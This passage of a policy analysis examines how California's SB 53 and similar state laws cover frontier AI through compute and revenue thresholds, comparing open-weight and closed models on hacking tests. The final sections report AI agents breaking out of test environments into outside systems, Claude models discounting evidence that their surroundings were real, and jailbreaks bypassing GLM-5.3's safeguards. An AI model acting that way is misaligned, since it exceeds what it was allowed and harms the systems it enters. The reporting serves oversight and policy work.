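Even if today's duties prevent little harm directly, they may help governments write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting for more evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. The report's answer is to trust companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

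The state has to begin with the companies because they know the most about their models. The Assembly committee compared the situation to that of the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The companies already have much of the information, so Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure to be a relatively small burden. They also recommend starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that important reports aren't lost among trivial ones, and widening it as officials learn more. SB 53 does start with a narrow definition, but Singer and Phillips-Robins worry that its high bar could leave governments with too little information to deal with future harms.

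After an accident, published safety policies might also help a jury decide what counts as reasonable care, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The same article observed that once California lawmakers had dropped the audits, enforcement was more "trust" than "verify". Illinois has audits, so it comes closer to "verify" than California does.

Two other criticisms are harder to answer. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. It argues that disclosure changes behavior only when backed by enforcement and performance standards. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which mostly approves of the law, warns that companies may file quarterly summaries as a formality, even when nothing has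 changed, making the useful information hard to find.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the last word, and that California will need stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

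Governor Newsom acted sooner than that. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In November the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

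This is good evidence against the fear that a weak law would make California's lawmakers complacent. It is much weaker evidence that SB 53's disclosures led to the new proposals, because the state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

### Why the sponsors left small developers out

SB 53 focused only on "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier", which were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models, according to a statement, apparently Wiener's own, in a California Senate floor analysis. Anthropic, a frontier developer that supported the bill, similarly wrote in a letter reprinted by the Assembly committee that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

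Anthropic also argued that the law would protect careful companies from their competitors. As models become more powerful, a laboratory may be tempted to cut its safety work to keep up, and a legal duty makes that harder for every company it covers. Anthropic had an interest in saying so because it already published a safety policy and its rivals would have to match it. The argument is still sound for competition among large developers, but the law doesn't protect them from an uncovered rival that competes by skipping the same work.

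Adam Billen, who spoke for SB 53 at a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, said the final amendments added transparency duties for frontier developers below the revenue threshold, in line with the working group's recommendations. The bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, would also give start-ups and researchers access to computing power, according to *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025), a statement from Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors.

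Supporters could also say that a narrow law was the only kind they could get. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, while the narrower SB 53 became law and served as a model for two other states. But legislators were not the main obstacle, since both houses had passed SB 1047 and the Assembly committee had approved a broader version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0 before the final cuts. Billen said those changes resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others with a stake in the bill. This history is therefore better evidence of what Newsom would sign in 2025 than of how broad a state law can be.

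### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Critics and defenders mostly agree on the content of the statutes. Whether the laws lower risk by a useful amount depends on five factual questions.

1. Do the size thresholds catch the models that matter? If a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can do the same dangerous things as one above the line, the laws will miss it even if every company obeys them.
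2. Has harm come from covered models or uncovered ones? Defenders need covered models to account for a real share of the danger, and they need the companies that make them to stay ahead for long enough that others can prepare.
3. Can a state reach developers outside its borders? If it can, some of the gap is a matter of effort and drafting. If it can't, a lower threshold would do little about a foreign laboratory that ignores the law.
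4. Do the states enforce the laws against the companies they cover? The defenders' case assumes that companies keep their promises and disclose real risks, and companies have less reason to do either if nobody checks.
5. Do safety rules spread to other developers, or do they drive activity toward them? If uncovered developers copy the leading companies' precautions, the laws achieve more than their text suggests. If risky work and users move to developers with weaker safeguards, the laws achieve less, and could even do harm.

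## Whether the size thresholds catch the models that matter

No government publishes a list of the models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so any count depends on outside estimates. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three such models as of May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. CSIS concluded that, in practice, the heavier duties in California and New York would apply only to those three models and their two developers.

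That count is probably too low. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic's Claude Mythos used about that much. A commenter on another post, *My picture of the present in AI*, finds it plausible that Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud were the first models big enough to make full use of 10^27 FLOP. These are all informed guesses, not based on totals published by developers.

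If the guesses that Mythos used ten times the threshold's computation are right, the threshold easily covers it. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026 because of its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and CSIS reports that this led the White House to consider government review of such models before release. The threshold is less certain to cover capable models that are somewhat smaller than the largest ones.

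### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. The disclosure also said that many had used considerably less, and an Anthropic researcher later clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The figure can therefore be compared with SB 53's threshold, which also counts later training.

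Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer. To qualify, a company needs only to have started training one frontier model, and "most" suggests that some Claude models used more than 10^26 operations. But Anthropic's reporting duties don't cover the Claude models below the threshold. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk probably doesn't cover them either, because the Act defines that risk in terms of frontier models.

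So a model can be among the most capable available without meeting the legal definition of a frontier model. How often this has happened is unknown, because Anthropic gave no compute totals for individual models. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos, its sibling Claude Fable and probably Claude Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26 operations, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 used less. Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, but revised this after Anthropic's disclosure.

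Two older models show the same mismatch more clearly. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a correction that Willison reproduces in *Ethan Mollick*. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, one of the three models on the CSIS list, within days of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability and GPT-4.5 scores 137, according to the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's o3, which is also not on the list, scores 149.

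This is partly because of how the companies trained them. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its skill at tasks such as coding and science. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, but o3 was more capable overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the same index and o1 scores 142.5. Computation used for reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, but each operation can add far more ability there than in the first stage.

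The threshold is meant to identify the models most worth examining, but here it covered one model and excluded a rival that was at least as capable. The gap between them was small, at three points on an index compiled by a competitor, and general capability is not the same as danger.

### The same ability for less computation

A fixed threshold also loses accuracy over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. Their estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. For an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, this gives:

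**computation needed after *t* years = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t***

A developer could reproduce the ability with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two, which is less than 3% of the computation that triggers the law.

Estimates of this rate vary widely. Reason Foundation uses an older rule of thumb that efficiency doubles every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. At the other extreme, the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a 60-fold yearly gain for developers catching up with an existing model. A reader objected that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which would make them easy to improve on quickly.

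| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Computation needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | About 53 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | About 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute needed for an ability that first appears exactly at the threshold soon falls below it. If an ability first appears at 10^27 FLOP and the compute it needs falls sixfold a year, it would take about 15 months to reach 10^26. During that time, every model with the ability would be a frontier model, which is the head start that defenders of the laws rely on.

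These are averages across many skills, and nobody knows whether the compute needed to train a model falls as fast for designing pathogens as it does for mathematics. Uncovered developers may also catch up more slowly than the formula implies if the leading companies keep their better methods secret. Going by Nesov's comment, if Fable's first version took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods that became available in 2026 make training three times as efficient, a developer using those methods could now match it with 10^26 FLOP, which is right at the threshold.

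### Larger training runs push the other way

Developers also keep using more computation to train their models, so the law covers more of these models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that faster hardware and heavy investment could bring more developers under the law even if its text stays the same. When Anthropic corrected Mollick about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it added that its future models would be much bigger.

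The two trends affect different developers. Suppose a rich laboratory uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train its best model this year and three times as much next year. Next year's model, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is a frontier model. A smaller laboratory uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP in both years. If training methods become six times as efficient, its second model can do what would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, but the law still doesn't cover it.

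So the threshold may continue to cover the developers who spend the most while covering fewer of the models with any particular ability. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the law. To learn about new dangers early, the law only needs to cover whoever reaches them first, and growing training runs help keep those developers above the threshold. To control a known danger, the law would have to cover everyone who can reproduce it, which a fixed threshold can't do for long. Anthropic's disclosure casts some doubt on the first purpose as well, because at least some models that advanced the frontier did so without passing 10^26 operations.

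The threshold can also become too broad. Reason Foundation notes that it will keep covering old, inefficient models after cheaper ones have overtaken them. CSIS adds that models trained with around 10^26 operations might run for months without a serious incident while the frontier moves to 10^27 or beyond. Companies would then be writing risk reports on models that no longer pose unusual risk.

### Ways to gain ability below the threshold

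Anyone who learns of better methods can use them. A developer can also build on the abilities of an existing model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI after training, lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier abilities below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more computation when the model runs.

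SB 53 handles these techniques unevenly. It deals with fine-tuning fairly well when a company modifies its own model, because the original training run counts toward the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the first stage of training, so whether a fine-tuned model reaches the threshold depends mostly on whether the earlier run counts. The earlier run probably also counts when a developer expands its own model, since expansion is a material modification. The Act is less clear about reused parts, because it doesn't specify how much of an earlier model's computation should count if a developer takes only some of its components.

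Distillation is a larger gap. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model and 2 × 10^25 to train a student on its outputs. Only the teacher counts as a frontier model, though the student may keep most of the teacher's skill. Even a covered company could keep the teacher for internal use and sell only the student. Its framework and its confidential summaries to the state would still have to cover the teacher, but it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report on either model, because the teacher is never deployed and the student isn't a frontier model.

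The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered some distilled models. CSIS thinks lawmakers added this clause in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, and probably dropped it because they saw its limits. The clause would not have covered small, powerful models made in other ways. That is a weak reason to remove it, because New York put nothing in its place and a rule that closes one known gap is still useful when others remain.

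The fourth technique needs no further training. A user can let a model work through a problem in many more steps, or have it make a hundred attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* surveyed the existing compute thresholds and found that every one of them counts training computation and none attaches a duty to computation spent in use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that this leads policymakers to underestimate what a model can do, and proposes a rough score that includes both:

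**score = *a* × log(training computation) + *b* × log(computation in use)**

The weights *a* and *b* express how much each kind of computation contributes. If they are equal, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match one trained with 10^26 by using ten times as much computation on each task. If computation on each task has half the weight of training computation, the smaller model needs a hundred times as much. This substitution probably works better for finding software flaws, where a program can test each attempt, than for laboratory advice, where the user may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

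This score would be hard to turn into a legal threshold. The developer knows before release how much compute went into training, but customers decide afterward how much to use when running the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use as much as they can buy. For that reason, a legislature could reasonably decide to count only training compute. It would then need another way to notice a small model that becomes dangerous when people run it for a long time.

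For these reasons, some researchers reject fixed thresholds altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism applies more strongly to the state laws, in which the threshold alone determines which models are covered, than to a system that uses a threshold as a first filter and lets a regulator add the models it misses.

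### The revenue test

The revenue test causes a different kind of error because it determines whether a developer owes more than the basic duties, not which models count as frontier models. The Assembly's privacy committee added the test to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to its analysis of the bill that month.

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post by a critic of the bill, grants that there are practical reasons to spare small firms but argues that the company-size test contradicts the bill's purpose. It is hard to dispute that, if the danger comes from what a model can do, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no safer because a small start-up trained it.

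The test's delay makes this worse. A well-funded laboratory with almost no sales could release its first frontier model in February 2027 and earn $3 billion from it by December, but it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Millions of people could use the model for nearly eleven months while its developer owed only the basic duties.

For now, this exemption seems to matter less than the compute threshold. Both developers on the CSIS list expected revenues in the billions, so the revenue test exempted neither. The main risk is that it will exempt future companies that raise enough money for a very large training run before they have customers. A measure proposed for the California ballot would address such companies by using valuation, capital raised or spending instead, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

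The test counts all of a company's revenue, but the law applies to a large company only if it starts training a frontier model. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. It warns that the law could discourage them from building frontier models. That number overstates the problem, because the post also expects nearly all of them to license a model from someone else.

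Counting all revenue also has a clear advantage. Because SB 53 includes the revenue of all affiliates, a rich technology group can't escape the heavier duties by giving away its models or placing its laboratory in a subsidiary with few sales, as it could if only AI revenue counted. A large retailer that trains a frontier model can also afford to write a safety framework, even if it has never sold any AI.

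### Who can move the threshold

Any fixed threshold goes out of date, so whether it keeps catching the models that matter depends largely on who can change it and how quickly. SB 1047 would have let a state agency redefine the covered models by regulation, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. An early draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a more limited version of this power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that lawmakers replaced that power with a yearly report from the California Department of Technology.

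This change mattered less for developers behind the frontier than it may seem, since the attorney general would have needed the Legislature's approval to cover them. But it did remove an official's duty to send lawmakers a proposal if such developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk.

The statute, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, requires the department to recommend definitions that keep "frontier developer" focused on developers at the frontier of AI and "large frontier developer" focused on well-resourced ones. The department could recommend a different compute threshold, but a proposal to cover poorly funded developers well behind the frontier would go against the Legislature's aims.

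The procedure is also slow. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027. If the report recommends a lower threshold and the Legislature passes it during 2027, it could take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the time of the report would need only 1.7 × 10^25 by then. Lawmakers would have to set the threshold well below the current frontier to keep up.

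The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold than California's law. Providers of general-purpose models above 10^23 FLOP must have basic technical documentation and a copyright policy, according to CSIS. Heavier duties, including model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity, begin at 10^25 FLOP. On the May 2026 estimates, about eighteen models would be subject to these heavier duties, compared with three above California's threshold. Unlike California, the EU has no revenue test that would exempt a well-funded start-up from them.

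The lower European threshold helps only for a while. On the sixfold estimate, an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP will fall below it in about 15 months. The European AI Office's power to designate a smaller model is more durable, because the office can act on what a model does, however much computation its training used. It could designate a distilled model, for instance, without a special rule on distillation. But this power leaves developers less certain, because they can't rule out designation just by adding up their computation. The office also has to find out about a dangerous model before it can designate it, and by then people may have downloaded the weights.

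No official in the three states has a comparable power. Lawmakers there set a clear threshold, so developers can usually tell in advance whether the law will cover them. If the threshold turns out to be in the wrong place, officials must wait for new legislation.

### Companies do their own counting

Developers also determine for themselves whether a model has passed the threshold. SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to state how much computation was used in training, and a company that believes its model falls below 10^26 operations doesn't have to file an explanation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer has left something out of its count.

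Anthropic's disclosure shows how little outsiders can check. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the company's training computation had typically been too high. Nesov's earlier figure for the Opus 4 models was at least three times too high for any that used less than 10^26. An error of that size doesn't matter for a model at 10^27, but it makes an outside estimate nearly useless for a model near the threshold.

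Honest companies could also disagree about the total. The statute counts the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention failed runs, small experiments or the computation used to generate training data with another model. It also counts operations without regard to their precision. Developers can train a model with 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, and Nesov notes that chips have usually performed about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. Two companies could therefore rent the same chips for the same number of months and report totals that differ by a factor of two, and the law might require a transparency report from only one of them.

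The Legislature seems to have anticipated some of this. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the Department of Technology must aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". It must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and how complicated that judgment is. These aims conflict because developers can easily plan computation in advance, but outsiders have difficulty checking it. Test results are easier to check but are available only after training.

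New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to register, so the public will learn which companies consider themselves covered. A company that wrongly decides it isn't covered won't appear on the register. To identify one, an official would need its training records, which California's SB 53 doesn't routinely require companies to hand over.

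## Whether harm comes from covered or uncovered models

The defenders' argument depends on how long the covered companies' head start lasts. Several groups have measured this gap, but they compare closed models with open-weight ones, or American models with Chinese ones, and neither comparison exactly matches the legal division between covered and uncovered developers. Amazon, for example, now publishes the weights of a large model called Ergo. It earns far more than $500 million a year, so it would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, may already have passed that threshold with its open-weight Kimi models, but it hasn't published how much compute it used.

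Open-weight models are still the best available proxy for uncovered models. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where at least seven developers release capable ones, according to *Red Lines* (2026). Open-weight developers also lose control of their models on release, whatever their legal duties.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, starts from the day a model's weights became public. He takes the model's score on a common index of ability and looks back to the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high:

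**lag = date of the open weights − date when a closed model first reached that score**

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and by December 3 it was 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The covered companies' internal models therefore probably lead by more than any public comparison can show.

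Other estimates are based on different tests. Epoch AI averages the gap over the best open-weight models since January 2026, using its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares American and Chinese models across five subjects, as in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Two estimates cover only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's data.

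| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
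| AISI | Hacking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Much of the spread in estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, and they also choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them secret, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so its figure deserves more weight. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on par with leading American models at finding software vulnerabilities.

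Most careful estimates of the gap fall between four and eight months. That is long enough to fix known flaws in a widely used program, but probably too short for hospitals and small utilities to replace old systems. The gap has also narrowed in hacking, where AISI measured it at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

### What tests of Chinese models found

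An overall lag can hide large differences between subjects. To combine its tests, CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

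The widest gaps were in agentic work, where a model has to plan and use tools over many steps. On a set built from 285 difficult hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, based on a subset of the samples, against 71% for GPT-5.5. It scored 44% against 78% at porting programs from one language to another. The scores were closer in science, at 90% against 96% on one test and 74% against 79% on another that covers physics, chemistry and biology.

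This pattern suggests that the eight-month lead may not apply to every danger. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon may depend more on scientific knowledge than on the skills where DeepSeek lagged furthest, so the lead for that danger could be shorter. But written science questions are a poor test of whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, which CAISI did not test.

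Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its general ability comparable to that of an American model from December 2025 and its hacking ability comparable to that of one from February 2026. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models tested and allowed help with building cyberattacks. People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove whatever safeguards it has.

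A month later the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's model before K3.1 Pro. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One gave the model 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and awarded credit for each step toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Those percentages understate the difference, because Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which is usually an attacker's goal. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

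The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, no security tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to break into.

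### GLM-5.3 and the patch gap

By August the gap looked smaller. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners and then published the weights under a permissive license. The delay was short, but it is some evidence against the view that uncovered developers are careless.

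GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for the first stage of training as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of word fragments in the training text. Even if GLM-5.3 used all its parameters at every step, which large models now seldom do, it would need about 52 trillion fragments to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It was therefore probably below the threshold, unless later training added a great deal of computation.

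*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), quotes a CAISI assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, so it has an interest in that comparison. But other testers also found the model dangerous. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

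The most practical test used Firefox. Mozilla publishes security fixes before every user has received the update, so an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws this way in six recent releases of the browser, without human help and for about $1,000 of computation. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

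GLM-5.3 also gives an idea of how much defenders can do with a head start. In April, between four and five months before Z.ai released the model's weights, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a group of defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, Fasano and colleagues report, but those flaws also have to be fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, in which the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. If those proportions are typical, the defenders could not fix most of what they found, even with the head start.

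### Moonshot's attempt to weaken its own model

Moonshot AI is a rare case of an open-weight developer that reduced a dangerous ability in its model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published the result. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model has the same base as Kimi K3 but used much more computation in later training. The model became better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as that training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this skill to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

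Moonshot measured the effect of this by comparing the released model with a version trained on all the data. Each version received the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained on all the data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older Kimi K3 had succeeded on only 33%.

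Later training raised the model's success rate on hacking tasks by 57.5 percentage points, and removing the data lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but that will make little difference to an attacker who can try many targets. General coding skill seems to supply most of what a model needs to write attacks, so a developer can't remove the danger by filtering out a narrow set of training data.

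Moonshot says that, as a principle, open weights should not extend the limits of what any model can do in hacking. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Later British tests roughly support this. On three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, though neither model completed the hardest network, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The open weights came about five months after Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while the ability freely available to everyone had risen.

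None of the three state laws required Moonshot to do this. Its statement of principle resembles what SB 53 requires large developers to include in a framework, but no state can fine Moonshot for dropping the principle if the company isn't covered.

### Who was behind the incidents

Tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, but the record of actual incidents begins with accidents at the leading companies. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) lists the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents among several cases of AI agents escaping from test environments. The others include agents from Anthropic and an agent, apparently Moonshot's Kimi K3, that independent security researchers reported.

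Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside systems. One, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini had gotten into three companies' systems.

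People have also deliberately used these companies' models to cause harm. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about thirty targets and broken into a few of them. The model carried out most of that operation, and people intervened at a handful of decisions.

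Documented attacks with open-weight models are harder to find. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malicious software that used an open-weight model to generate commands to run on victims' computers. CERT-UA linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 32 billion parameters and must have taken far less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

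The table groups these cases by what the laws would cover. For accidents in tests, the developer is counted as responsible, though outside evaluators may have run some of the tests. The 2025 cases happened before any of the three laws took effect, so the table shows how today's rules would apply to them.

| Case | Developer covered? | Model above the threshold? | Does a state safety law bind whoever was responsible? |
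|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Claude models enter outside systems in tests, 2026 | Yes | Probably for Mythos 5, unknown for others | Yes |
| Meta model enters a company's systems, 2026 | Probably | Unknown | Probably |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems, 2026 | Probably | Unknown | Probably |
| Kimi K3 escapes a test environment, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |
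| Criminal extorts 17 organizations with Claude Code, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Chinese state group attacks about thirty targets with Claude Code, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Malware uses Qwen2.5-Coder in Ukraine, 2025 | Unknown | No | No |

Most of the known cases involve a developer that the laws cover or probably cover. This suggests that *s*, the covered developers' share in the formula for total risk, is large, as the defenders' argument requires.

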